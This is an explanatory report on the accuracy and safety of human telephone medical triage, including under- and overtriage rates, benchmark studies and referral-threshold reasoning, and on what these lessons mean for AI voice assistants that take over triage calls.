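# Lessons from telephone medical triage for AI voice assistants that give high-stakes advice

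## How telephone triage works and what a voice assistant takes over

Telephone triage means deciding by phone how urgent a caller's problem is and what care it needs. The person who answers cannot examine the patient but must choose between an ambulance, a trip to the emergency department, an appointment and advice on managing at home. Staff call the choice the disposition.

Britain opened a national advice line, NHS Direct, in 1998 and replaced it with NHS 111 in 2014. Australia opened healthdirect in 2006, and Portugal, the Netherlands and Canada run their own services, according to *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017), an overview of ten systematic reviews. The United States has local lines but no government-backed national one. Governments set up these lines largely to take pressure off family doctors and emergency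 departments. Two of the ten reviews concluded that doctors and nurses can settle about half of calls with telephone advice alone.

Voice assistants, AI systems that hold a spoken conversation, now handle parts of telephone triage calls. Some only record the caller's name and reason for calling, but vendors also offer versions that tell callers where to go for care.

### One call, from greeting to goodbye

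Suppose a woman rings NHS 111 at nine in the evening about her father, who is 71 and has had a pain high in his stomach since lunch. The call handler who answers is trained but has no clinical qualification, and uses software to triage calls. The handler first has to establish who is ill, because the daughter is describing someone else's pain and may be guessing at parts of it. The handler also takes the father's age, his location and a number to ring if the line drops.

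The handler next checks for immediate danger by reading questions from NHS Pathways, a triage algorithm, which is a fixed set of questions and rules that leads from a symptom to a disposition. According to NHS Digital's *How it works*, the opening module covers consciousness, breathing, choking, fitting, and serious conditions that callers commonly declare themselves, such as a heart attack or a stroke. The designers gave declared conditions a fast route because callers who name a well-known emergency are often right. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. The module rules out only some life-threatening conditions, and it could miss a heart attack that feels like stomach pain.

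The handler then takes the history, starting by picking the main or worst symptom on a picture of the body. Each answer determines the next question. The handler asks about urgent possibilities first, so a longer series of questions generally means a milder problem. The daughter's first description matters a lot, since "stomach" and "chest" can lead to different sets of questions. If she cannot name one main symptom, the handler should ask a clinician for advice.

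The questions end in a disposition, which specifies what skills the patient needs and how soon. NHS Pathways does not diagnose. *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, by NHS Digital, makes clear that it assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call, so a disposition that was right at nine o'clock may be wrong by midnight. The handler therefore follows the disposition and the advice that goes with it with safety-netting advice, which tells the caller what to watch for, by when, and what to do if it happens. Finally, the handler completes the record, which the next clinician relies on, as does anyone who later has to work out what went wrong.

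### Undertriage and overtriage

A triage error is either undertriage, which gives a case a lower urgency than it needs, or overtriage, which gives it a higher one.

| | Treated as urgent | Treated as non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly urgent** | Correct | Undertriage |
| **Truly non-urgent** | Overtriage | Correct |

Sensitivity (the top row) is the share of truly urgent cases that staff treat as urgent. Specificity (the bottom row) is the share of non-urgent cases that staff treat as non-urgent. Neither figure means much alone, since a service that sent everyone an ambulance would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

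When emergencies are rare, most urgent dispositions can go to patients who do not need them, even if sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high. For example, a hypothetical service might receive 1,000 calls, 50 of them urgent, and triage them with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its staff would recognise 45 of the urgent cases and miss 5. They would also give an urgent disposition to 190 of the 950 callers who did not need one. Only 45 of the 235 urgent dispositions, or about 19%, would go to patients with an urgent problem.

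Real services use more than two levels of urgency, so an evaluator has to decide which levels count as "urgent". The evaluator also has to decide which cases truly were urgent, for instance by checking later hospital admissions or having an expert judge the recording of the call. Published error rates vary widely partly because studies make these choices differently.

### Who takes the call, and what the software does

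In most countries a nurse conducts the call. Sexton, Dale and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of telephone triage with decision software in *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, and nurses did the triage in 26 of them. Australia's nurse-led 1800MEDICARE line logged more than a million calls in ten months, according to Yesil (2026) in *Over 170,000 Emergency Visits Diverted by Triage Service*. Other services use doctors, who may resolve only slightly more calls by telephone than nurses do. One review summarised by Lake and colleagues found that doctors handled 62% of calls by telephone advice alone and nurses 59%.

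In England and Scotland, call handlers speak to callers first. According to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, NHS 111 receives more than 50,000 calls a day, and handlers refer about half of them for further clinical attention after asking their questions. A clinician, usually a nurse, then goes through the problem again. NHS Pathways has a separate clinician-only module for checking a handler's assessment or taking over a call that has become too complex.

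Call handlers depend on the software for the questions, their order and the disposition. Clinicians using the same system must apply their own knowledge, and its instructions for use include a warning against relying solely on its output. Many North American nurse lines instead use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, guidelines named after the two physicians who wrote them. The nurse chooses the guideline that fits the symptom, asks its questions from most to least urgent, and can depart from the suggested disposition when something about the call seems wrong.

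A voice assistant that reads out an algorithm's questions resembles the call handler more than the nurse. Researchers have studied call handlers much less, which makes it harder to find a human benchmark for the assistant. Only a few of the studies that Sexton and colleagues found in their review involved call handlers, and they conclude that the safety and effectiveness of triage without clinicians should be evaluated.

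### How builders construct a voice assistant

Most designs follow one of two patterns. In a chain, speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Another component judges when the caller has finished speaking. The links in the chain pass text to one another, so engineers can log it, search it for red flags (symptoms or facts that by themselves call for urgent care) and block a dangerous reply before the caller hears it. But a mistake early in the chain can affect every later step. If the transcript has "no pain" where the caller said "now pain", the language model can't tell the difference from the text. Ordinary transcripts also leave out the breathlessness or slurring that an experienced nurse would notice.

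A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. It can respond faster, and in principle it can use how the caller sounds as well as the words. But there is no written reply for a safety filter to check before the caller hears it, and any transcript is a by-product that may not match what the model acted on.

Builders also have to decide how to apply the clinical rules, and this choice probably matters as much for safety as the handling of sound. The language model can conduct the whole assessment from its training and instructions, or it can manage the conversation while a separate triage algorithm selects the questions and the disposition. In April 2026, the American company Ellipsis Health announced a system of the second kind, in which its voice agent, Sage, talks to the patient and the symptom assessment follows protocols from another firm, Clearstep. The company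 also advertises that Sage analyses vocal cues for signs of emotion, which is a different task from detecting that a caller is short of breath.

A language model can still influence triage that follows fixed rules. In CallSphere's *Reducing ER Boarding with AI Voice Triage*, a vendor's account of its own design, the agent verifies the caller's identity, sorts the complaint into a category, screens for red flags and then applies a matching Schmitt-Thompson protocol by deterministic rules. The agent has to sort the complaint from the caller's own words, and if it chose the wrong category, the software would apply the wrong protocol.

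### Which stages the assistant takes over

Deployments differ most in how far into the call the assistant goes before a clinician takes responsibility.

| Stage of the call | Intake only | Assessment, clinician decides | Autonomous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ill, and why they ring | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Immediate danger | Clinician, but the assistant must pass on any red flag | Assistant, then clinician | Assistant |
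| History | Clinician | Assistant, with further questions from the clinician | Assistant |
| Disposition | Clinician | Clinician | Assistant |
| Advice and safety-netting | Clinician | Clinician | Assistant |
| Record | Both | Both | Assistant |

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses a voice agent called Sage mainly for intake. Sage collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests, according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the institute was extending the agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Yesil (2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26% and that the projected saving is 7,200 staff hours a year.

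Filtering calls requires more judgment than taking a message, because classing a call as administrative means deciding that it contains nothing a nurse needs to hear. A patient on chemotherapy, for example, may call to move an appointment and mention feeling a little hot. Yesil gives low-grade fever as an example of a symptom that automated intake must catch, since in these patients it can signal a life-threatening infection. The drop in nurse calls is good evidence that the agent saves nurses time, but it doesn't show whether any of the diverted callers should have reached a nurse, so Yesil advises health systems to track how accurately such agents escalate calls.

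The same product can occupy several places on the scale. Greenspace Health's *How to Complete Assessments with Your Patients using Sage (Voice Assessments)* describes a narrower use, still in beta, in which Sage calls patients, verifies their identity, asks them the questions in a scheduled assessment and records their answers. With Clearstep's protocols attached, Sage can move from a routine check-in to assessing symptoms and guiding the patient to a level of care. A buyer therefore has to ask which stages the product will handle on their line.

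In the middle of the scale, the assistant gathers the history and a clinician chooses the disposition. Infermedica, a maker of triage software, offers a voice agent for what it calls pre-triage. Infermedica's *When AI picks up* shows that the nurse sees a summary of the agent's call while speaking to the patient, along with prompts for further questions. The results screen lists the software's recommended level, the nurse's own recommendation and the patient's decision side by side, which would let a service track how often its nurses overrule the software. AI can also support human decisions without speaking at all. *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that pairs AI-supported triage with oncology nurses to route patients' symptom calls.

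Autonomous advice is the category with the least evidence. CallSphere's design belongs here, but a design described on a vendor's blog isn't evidence of how well the system works. The better-documented examples, such as automated follow-up calls after cataract surgery, cover a narrow group of patients and a short list of questions. A line that anyone can call about anything is a much harder setting.

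Many more voice agents work on lines that do not offer triage. Vocca's phone agents, for example, handle more than a million calls a month for medical practices, according to *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents* (Pennic, 2026). Some patients will still describe urgent symptoms to these agents.

### The NHS App's triage tool does not use the phone

In Britain's largest AI triage project, patients use a tool in the NHS App and answer its questions on screen rather than by voice. The tool adapts the questions to their answers and may request photos. It then writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and staff contact the patient by phone or text message, as HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) explains. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes the tool more loosely, as either directing patients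 to a service or giving clinicians information. Under that description, some patients might be directed to a service before any clinician has looked at their answers.

NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of its July 2026 announcement and every user of the app by April 2028. It bases the expansion on a trial at one Sussex practice, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had just moved online from the phone. IBTimes UK's *Feeling Unwell?* reports plans for an app feature called My Companion that would let users type or speak their symptoms.

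### What other advice lines share with triage, and what they lack

Anyone building a voice assistant for high-stakes advice, whether on debt, poisoning, legal deadlines or violence at home, should find telephone triage worth studying. The adviser has only words and sounds to go on, often from someone other than the person at risk. Most calls are harmless, so a routine that works for most callers can run for weeks before it fails someone in danger. Some errors also do far more harm than others. Sending the 71-year-old to hospital with indigestion wastes an evening and a bed, whereas leaving him at home with a heart attack may kill him.

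The call handler seldom learns what happened to the patient, and there is little research on these outcomes either. In two decades of literature, Sexton and colleagues found only four studies that reported hospital admissions among triaged patients, and possible undertriage was a secondary topic in those studies. A voice assistant that talks to thousands of people a day learns nothing from those calls unless someone collects the outcomes.

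Other advice lines may lack the institutions that make medical triage workable. Medical triage sorts callers on an agreed scale of urgency, using questions that clinicians maintain. NHS Pathways is a regulated medical device whose users must complete training and continuing quality checks. Above all, a triage service can send a doubtful case to an ambulance crew or an emergency department, which will accept it at any hour without proof that the danger is real. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that the insurance agency eHealth turned to voice AI because of high call volumes, especially during Medicare's yearly enrolment period. A caller who chooses the wrong plan there may lose cover for a drug they depend on, and the line has no emergency service to refer them to. The operator of such a line first has to decide which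 member of staff will receive doubtful cases and how quickly that person must respond.

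## How often telephone triage misses urgent cases

Anyone deciding whether a voice assistant is safe enough needs to know how often the people who now answer these calls misjudge them. Huibers, Smits and colleagues reviewed 34 studies published between 1989 and 2009, most of them American or British, in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (2011). They counted undertriage as unsafe and overtriage as safe, and calculated three averages.

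| Contacts | Studies | Safe on average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients, unselected | 10 (4,934 contacts) | 97% | 96.5–97.4% |
| Real patients, highly urgent | 5 (1,266 contacts) | 89% | 86.7–90.2% |
| Simulated callers with high-risk problems | 10 | 46% | 42.7–49.8% |

A vendor and a critic could each quote one of these figures correctly and seem to be describing different services.

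### Why the three averages differ

The drop from 97% to 89% comes from the mix of callers. Most people who call an out-of-hours line are in no danger, and a caller who needs only self-care advice can't be undertriaged.

The mix of callers can't explain the drop from 89% to 46%, because both figures concern urgent cases. Huibers and colleagues attribute much of it to how researchers decide which disposition was right. Researchers who use simulated callers (trained people who present a scripted case) write each case to have one clearly correct disposition, fix that answer before the call, and count every departure from it. Studies of real calls usually rely on experts who review the contact afterwards. Real cases often allow several defensible decisions, and the patient's condition may have changed by the time of the review. Many callers who sounded in danger turn out to have something milder,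 and an expert who knows that may forgive a low-urgency disposition. An expert who works from the written record also sees only what the triager wrote down, and the record may not show that the triager left out a question.

Of the ten studies that used simulated callers, six tested emergency departments and urgent care centres, and only the three most recent, including a national Dutch study, tested out-of-hours primary care. The share of safe contacts ranged from 9% to 100%, so the 46% average doesn't describe any particular service. Huibers and colleagues suggest that studies of real patients are the most valid, but acknowledge that simulated callers may give a more objective measurement. For urgent callers, the true share of safe contacts probably lies between 46% and 89%.

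Individual studies also change the averages. One covered only calls that staff had not forwarded to a doctor, and half of those were judged unsafe. Excluding it raises the average safe share for unselected contacts from 97% to 98%, which cuts the unsafe share by about a third. A 2009 study of ambulance dispatchers has a larger effect because it supplies 245 of the 1,266 highly urgent contacts. Excluding it raises the average safe share for highly urgent contacts from 89% to 93%. Huibers and colleagues write that 70% of the contacts in that study were unsafe, but their averages are consistent only with about 70% being safe.

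A buyer has little reason to dismiss either study as unusual, because an autonomous assistant would also handle calls that no clinician checks.

### How a good overall figure hides missed emergencies

Suppose two triage lines each take 10,000 calls, of which 2% are urgent, and both handle all their other calls safely. One line misses 11% of its urgent cases, as in the studies of real patients, and the other misses 54%, as in the studies with simulated callers.

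| | Line missing 11% | Line missing 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls | 200 | 200 |
| Urgent calls missed | 22 | 108 |
| Calls handled safely overall | 99.8% | 98.9% |

One line misses about five times as many emergencies as the other, but their overall safety rates differ by less than one percentage point because few calls are urgent. An auditor who listened to 100 random calls from each line would hear about two urgent calls per line, far too few to tell which line misses more.

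The 2% assumption isn't extreme. Even among out-of-hours patients with chest pain, only 1.5% to 3.6% have an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, according to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*.

In the same example, a 97% average safety rate would mean 300 unsafe calls in 10,000, which is more than the total number of urgent callers. If the line missed 11% of its emergencies, only 22 of those 300 errors would be missed emergencies. The rest would involve people who should have had care somewhat sooner or at a somewhat higher level. Even an accurate overall safety figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a line detects emergencies, so a buyer should also ask for its sensitivity.

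### Real calls checked against the final diagnosis

Researchers can avoid much of the argument about expert opinion by using patients' final diagnoses. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) did this in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*. They studied 1,269 patients who had called Dutch out-of-hours services with symptoms suggesting a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). They listened to recordings of the calls and got each patient's final diagnosis from the family doctor. Of these patients, 696 had had a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack or another life-threatening event.

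Dutch triage nurses use a national algorithm that proposes an urgency level, which they can overrule. The researchers counted help within three hours as adequate for a transient ischaemic attack or minor stroke, and help within an hour as adequate for anything worse. By that standard, the algorithm alone had a sensitivity of 72%, missing about 195 of the 696 patients who needed urgent help. The nurses overruled it in 43% of calls, raising the urgency twice as often as they lowered it. This increased sensitivity to 86% and roughly halved the number of missed cases. Specificity fell from 48% to 40%, so the nurses also sent more people for urgent care who did not need it.

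The nurses' judgment was preventing about half of the algorithm's misses, and a voice assistant that read out the questions and applied the rules without a nurse would lose that protection. However, a Dutch analysis of stroke calls found no significant difference in accuracy between calls where nurses overruled the tool and calls where they didn't, according to *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances* (Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024), a review for Ireland's Health Research Board. Nurses may overrule the tool mostly in harder calls, in which case equal accuracy could still mean that their judgment helped.

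Figures for heart problems are similar. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that, in a regional study, the Dutch algorithm underestimated the urgency of 27% of chest-pain patients who had an acute coronary syndrome or another life-threatening event. Its designers had based the chest-pain questions on expert consensus, and nobody had validated them before they came into use. Burns and colleagues report a sensitivity of 78.5% for acute coronary syndrome in another study of Dutch calls. Ambulance call handlers may do better on time-critical conditions. A review cited in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* puts their sensitivity between 78% and 95.6%, although specificity was as low as 15.4%.

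All of these figures probably understate how often telephone triage misses urgent cases. Erkelens and colleagues found their calls by searching the notes for diagnostic codes and words such as "face drooping", so they would have left out a stroke that the caller described and the nurse recorded as tiredness. Most studies of chest pain would likewise leave out the 71-year-old whose heart attack feels like stomach pain.

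### Doctors, nurses and software

From 2014 Denmark had two systems of out-of-hours telephone triage. In the Central Denmark Region, family doctors answered the phone and had no decision software. In the capital region, nurses had to use software and could pass a call to a physician. These physicians came from many specialities and took about a third of calls directly, and the software was optional for them. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,294 randomly selected recordings from late 2016. Students beeped out clues to the triager's profession, and 24 doctors then scored the calls on a validated checklist, one doctor per call.

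| | Family doctors, no software | Nurses, software required | Other physicians, software optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Undertriage of any degree | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Overtriage of any degree | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 35.9% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
| Mean length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

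Nurses using software undertriaged about half as often as family doctors (relative risk 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.93). They also overtriaged about twice as often and spent nearly two minutes longer on each call. "Clinically relevant" here includes moderate undertriage, which the checklist defines as unlikely to have severe consequences.

The study had no group of nurses working without the software, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the nurses' training, the regular audits of their calls or the option of handing a difficult caller to a physician. Graversen and colleagues acknowledge this. The physicians who could choose to use the software were no safer than the family doctors who had none. A voice assistant running a similar algorithm would not necessarily match the nurses' 3.7%.

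The assessors' general impressions also differed from their detailed scores. They gave family doctors a median of 7 out of 10 for overall professional quality and nurses only 6, although the nurses had done better on most of the individual items. The assessors also scored triagers from their own background somewhat higher, and the panel included no nurses. When the researchers adjusted for this, the comparison generally moved further in the nurses' favour. A buyer who asks a few clinicians for their general impression of a voice assistant's recordings may get an equally poor guide to its safety.

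Before the calls were assessed, the researchers excluded recordings with poor sound, calls in which language difficulties hampered the triage, and calls from someone who was not with the patient. These are likely to be among the hardest calls for a voice assistant, and the study has no figures on how well humans handled them.

A Swiss study shows how much the undertriage rate can depend on who judges the cases. Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, examined 556 children whose families had called a children's advice line before coming to an emergency department. Triage specialists at the hospitals judged that the line had undertriaged 8.1% of them. Experts in telephone medicine then listened to recordings of the disputed calls and lowered the figure to 3.8%.

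The lower figure may be fairer, because the experts judged what the adviser could have known at the time. But they reviewed only the calls that the hospital had marked as wrong, so their review could lower the error rate but never raise it. Most of the study's authors were employed by the company that runs the line. Anyone reading a vendor's undertriage figure should ask who decided which calls were errors, and whether those people also checked the calls that seemed fine.

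### Variation between nurses, and tiredness

The best evidence suggests that nurses' decisions hardly change over a shift, which weakens the common argument for automation that a machine never gets tired. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 231,076 calls to 174 specialist nurses on Sweden's national advice line. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data.

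The main comparison used the afternoon hours when shifts overlap. By then, morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Incoming calls went to whoever was free, so both groups took calls from the same pool of callers. If tiredness led nurses to take shortcuts, the morning group should have given higher urgency ratings to be safe, or defaulted more often to their usual rating for that type of complaint. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. Comparing calls just before a break with calls just after one produced the same result. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

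The researchers measured the ratings that nurses gave but had no data on whether those ratings were right. A tired nurse could give as many urgent ratings as a rested one but give them to the wrong people. The overlap comparison also covered only weekday afternoons, so it provides no evidence about night shifts. Still, anyone who argues that a voice assistant will be safer because it doesn't tire now needs evidence that tiredness causes triage errors.

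Variation between nurses is a better argument for automation. Among nurses who handled more than 200 calls, the share of callers rated as needing immediate care was 11.5% at the lower quartile and 19.5% at the upper. Some of this difference reflects working hours, because calls at night tend to be more urgent, but Andersson and colleagues think nurses' individual approaches probably contribute too.

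A voice assistant could apply the same threshold to everyone, so a caller's disposition would depend less on who answered. But an assistant with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake on every call of that kind, whereas if one nurse has a blind spot, the other 173 may not share it.

### What the reviews could not establish about deaths and harm

It is much harder to say whether any of these errors kill people. *Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload* (Chair, Chien and colleagues, 2024) pooled eight randomised trials with 40,002 participants. No trial reported an increase in deaths, emergency visits or hospital admissions, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Only one of the trials that compared telephone consultation with ordinary care measured deaths from all causes, and it was too small to detect an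 effect.

Reviewers disagree about whether an English trial of nurse triage, published in 1998, showed an increase in deaths. In the trial, 0.9% of patients in the triage group died, against 0.8% in the control group. Huibers and colleagues call the difference significant, while Chair and colleagues count the trial among those that showed no increase. Part of the difficulty is that the trials of telephone triage have been too small to detect such a difference reliably. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 130,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 0.9%. All eight trials together had less than a third of the patients needed for one group.

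Studies of routine records are larger, but they also have gaps. Burns and colleagues screened 10,687 records and found 14 studies good enough to include. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome. The lowest 30-day death rate was 0.2%, among callers with chest pain whom staff had not sent to an emergency department, and the highest was 1.5%, among Danish callers judged not to need an ambulance. These figures don't show how many patients would have survived with a different triage decision. The Danish researchers also couldn't link the records of almost half the patients in their group.

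The same service can look safe or unsafe depending on the measure. Telephone triage had no standard of its own, so Burns and colleagues used one from American trauma surgeons, who aim for undertriage below 5%. In a study of NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber, hospitals admitted 4.2% of the callers whom the line had directed to a lower level of care than an ambulance or an emergency department. That meets the target, but 9.6% of the same callers went to an emergency department within two days with a problem that staff there did not class as non-urgent.

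The studies of digital triage that Sexton and colleagues reviewed also suggest, but don't establish, that triage misses urgent cases. In one, doctors admitted 71 of the children who had come to an emergency department after a call, and 34 of them had been told to seek less urgent care. In another, patients who went to hospital after "non-urgent" advice were about as likely to need admission as those told to seek prompt care (37% against 38%). However, people who go to hospital against advice may well be those who have got worse since the call.

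Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls in England for 24 hours. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reports 4.9% undertriage and no intensive-care admissions within 72 hours. *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* reviews the whole literature and concludes that well-run nurse triage does not appear to raise mortality, but acknowledges that most of the evidence is observational. A fairer conclusion is that telephone triage doesn't cause deaths often enough for small trials to detect, and that little else is known.

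Estimates also vary because studies define errors differently. Among the studies that Huibers and colleagues collected, one reported risk incidents in 0.023% of calls, and another reported errors that could have threatened safety in 22%.

Many triage errors do no harm because callers ring back or go to hospital anyway, and most conditions worsen slowly enough to leave time for that. In the Yorkshire study, about 11% of callers whom NHS 111 had directed elsewhere still went to an emergency department within two days. The rates of death and admission after human triage therefore depend a good deal on callers correcting errors themselves. If callers trusted a voice assistant more than a nurse, the same undertriage rate could do more harm.

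### The figures to compare a voice assistant with

A voice assistant's results mean something only beside human results obtained in the same way.

| How the evaluator tests the assistant | Human figure for comparison |
|---|---|
| Experts score a random sample of real calls | Undertriage in 3.7% to 7.3% of calls, overtriage in 4.3% to 9.1% (Graversen and colleagues) |
| Evaluators follow up callers with possible stroke to a final diagnosis | Sensitivity 86% and specificity 40% for nurses using an algorithm (Erkelens and colleagues) |
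| Researchers review highly urgent real contacts | 89% safe, or 93% without the outlier (Huibers and colleagues) |
| Simulated callers present high-risk cases | 46% safe on average, from 9% to 100% (Huibers and colleagues) |
| Hospital records show admissions within three days among callers not sent to emergency care | 4.2% (Burns and colleagues) |

The percentages in this table have different denominators. The 3.7% for Danish nurses is a share of all calls, most of which were not urgent, while the Dutch nurses missed 14% of a group who all had a serious condition. An assistant that undertriages 4% of all its calls may therefore match the Danish nurses, or it may be missing most of its emergencies.

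An assistant that handles 80% of simulated emergencies correctly is not necessarily better than the human staff who averaged 46%, because its scripts may be easier than theirs. A fair comparison would have the line's own staff take the same simulated calls. For an assistant that gives advice without a nurse, the Dutch benchmark for stroke is the 86% that nurses and the algorithm reached together. An assistant that only matched the algorithm's 72% would miss twice as many stroke patients as the present service.

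Published studies of AI triage don't yet give an undertriage rate precise enough to compare with the human figures. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* pools three studies with a total of 1,303 cases and estimates a rate of 5%, which is close to the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 92%.

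## Setting the level of caution and passing calls to a clinician

Any triage line can reduce undertriage by treating more callers as urgent, but this increases overtriage. The error rates of human services therefore reflect how cautious those services chose to be, as well as how skilled their staff were. The builder of a voice assistant faces the same choice, and will make it by accident when writing a prompt or a scoring rule unless someone makes it deliberately.

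### The threshold for referring a caller

Suppose the chance that a caller has an emergency is p. Let C_under be the cost of leaving an emergency without urgent care, and C_over the cost of a needless referral. Keeping the caller at home costs p × C_under on average, and referring the caller costs (1 − p) × C_over. Referral is the better choice when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original form as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two forms are identical if B is the harm of a miss and H is the harm of a needless referral. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* extends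 the idea to referring a patient to a higher level of care.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is 1/51, or about 2%. Among callers exactly at the threshold, 50 of every 51 referrals will be needless, and the benefit to the one caller who needed referral just offsets the harm of the other 50.

The rule also applies when the assistant has learned nothing useful about a caller. In the earlier example of a service with 50 urgent calls in 1,000, such a caller has a 5% chance of an emergency, which is above the 2% threshold. An assistant on that service should therefore refer callers by default, and should have evidence before it advises anyone to stay at home.

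No dataset can supply the figure of 50. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. A parent who would have to take three children to hospital at midnight may choose a different weight from a clinical director. The operator should record the ratio and who approved it.

Builders rarely have a reliable probability for each caller, so they choose between settings for the whole system. The table compares three hypothetical settings on the same 1,000 calls, with losses measured in units of one needless referral.

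| Sensitivity / specificity | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | All referrals | Cost if a miss counts 50 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 90% | 10 | 95 | 135 | 595 | 1,095 |
| 90% / 80% | 5 | 190 | 235 | 440 | 690 |
| 98% / 50% | 1 | 475 | 524 | 525 | 575 |

At a ratio of 50 the middle setting is cheapest, and at 100 the most cautious one is.

The best threshold for referring a caller depends on how many calls the clinicians can take. If they can take 250, the most cautious setting leaves 274 callers waiting, some of them with emergencies. A needless referral then delays someone who is ill. If that raises the harm assigned to a needless referral from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. When capacity is fixed, a service does best to take the callers at highest risk first, so its actual threshold is the risk of the last caller it has room for.

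Whether callers follow cautious advice also matters. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber. About 69% of callers advised to go to an emergency department went within two days, as did 18% of those advised to look after themselves. In London, *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) found that 42% of callers advised to go to an emergency department did so as their next step and 34% used no service, although two-thirds of the records lacked the advice given.

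If ill and well callers ignore advice equally often, the threshold for referral stays at 2%, because a caller who stays at home brings neither the benefit nor the cost of a hospital visit. But the service pays for a clinician's time or an ambulance journey whatever the caller then does. If the advice changes the behaviour of only half of callers and the service still pays the full cost, the benefit of referring halves and the threshold rises to about 4%. None of these studies tested whether callers learn to ignore a line that refers too often.

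More caution can't make up for an assistant that is bad at telling ill callers from well ones. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* cites a helicopter emergency service with both 44% overtriage and 20% undertriage. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better questions or better judgment can reduce both.

### Call handlers and clinicians judging the same calls

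England's two-stage system triages calls cautiously, then passes some to a clinician. In the year to March 2026, clinicians assessed 21,500 NHS 111 calls a day, or 45% of those triaged, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026).

Sexton and colleagues (2025) examined 98,946 of these calls from three providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Call handlers triaged the callers using NHS Pathways, and 253 clinicians then triaged them again using different software, Odyssey. The researchers linked both triage ratings to hospital records for the next 24 hours, during which 21% of patients attended an emergency department or were admitted.

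| Level of urgency | Measure | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care within 6 hours | Sensitivity for emergency attendance | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Care within 6 hours | Sensitivity for hospital admission | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| Care within 2 hours | Share of all callers given this level or higher | 71% | 20% |
| Care within 2 hours | Share of those callers who attended | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Care within 1 hour | Specificity for emergency attendance | 65.4% | 97.7% |

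The call handlers' sensitivity of 93.5% and specificity of 65.4% come from different cut-offs, so it would be misleading to report them as a pair. At the one-hour cut-off, the study's numbers imply a sensitivity of only about 47% for call handlers and 20% for clinicians.

The clinicians were less cautious than the call handlers, but they seem to have told callers apart better. Based on the published counts, the clinicians' sensitivity at the two-hour level was 49% and their specificity was 87%. The call handlers came closest to that sensitivity at their one-hour level, where their specificity was only 65%.

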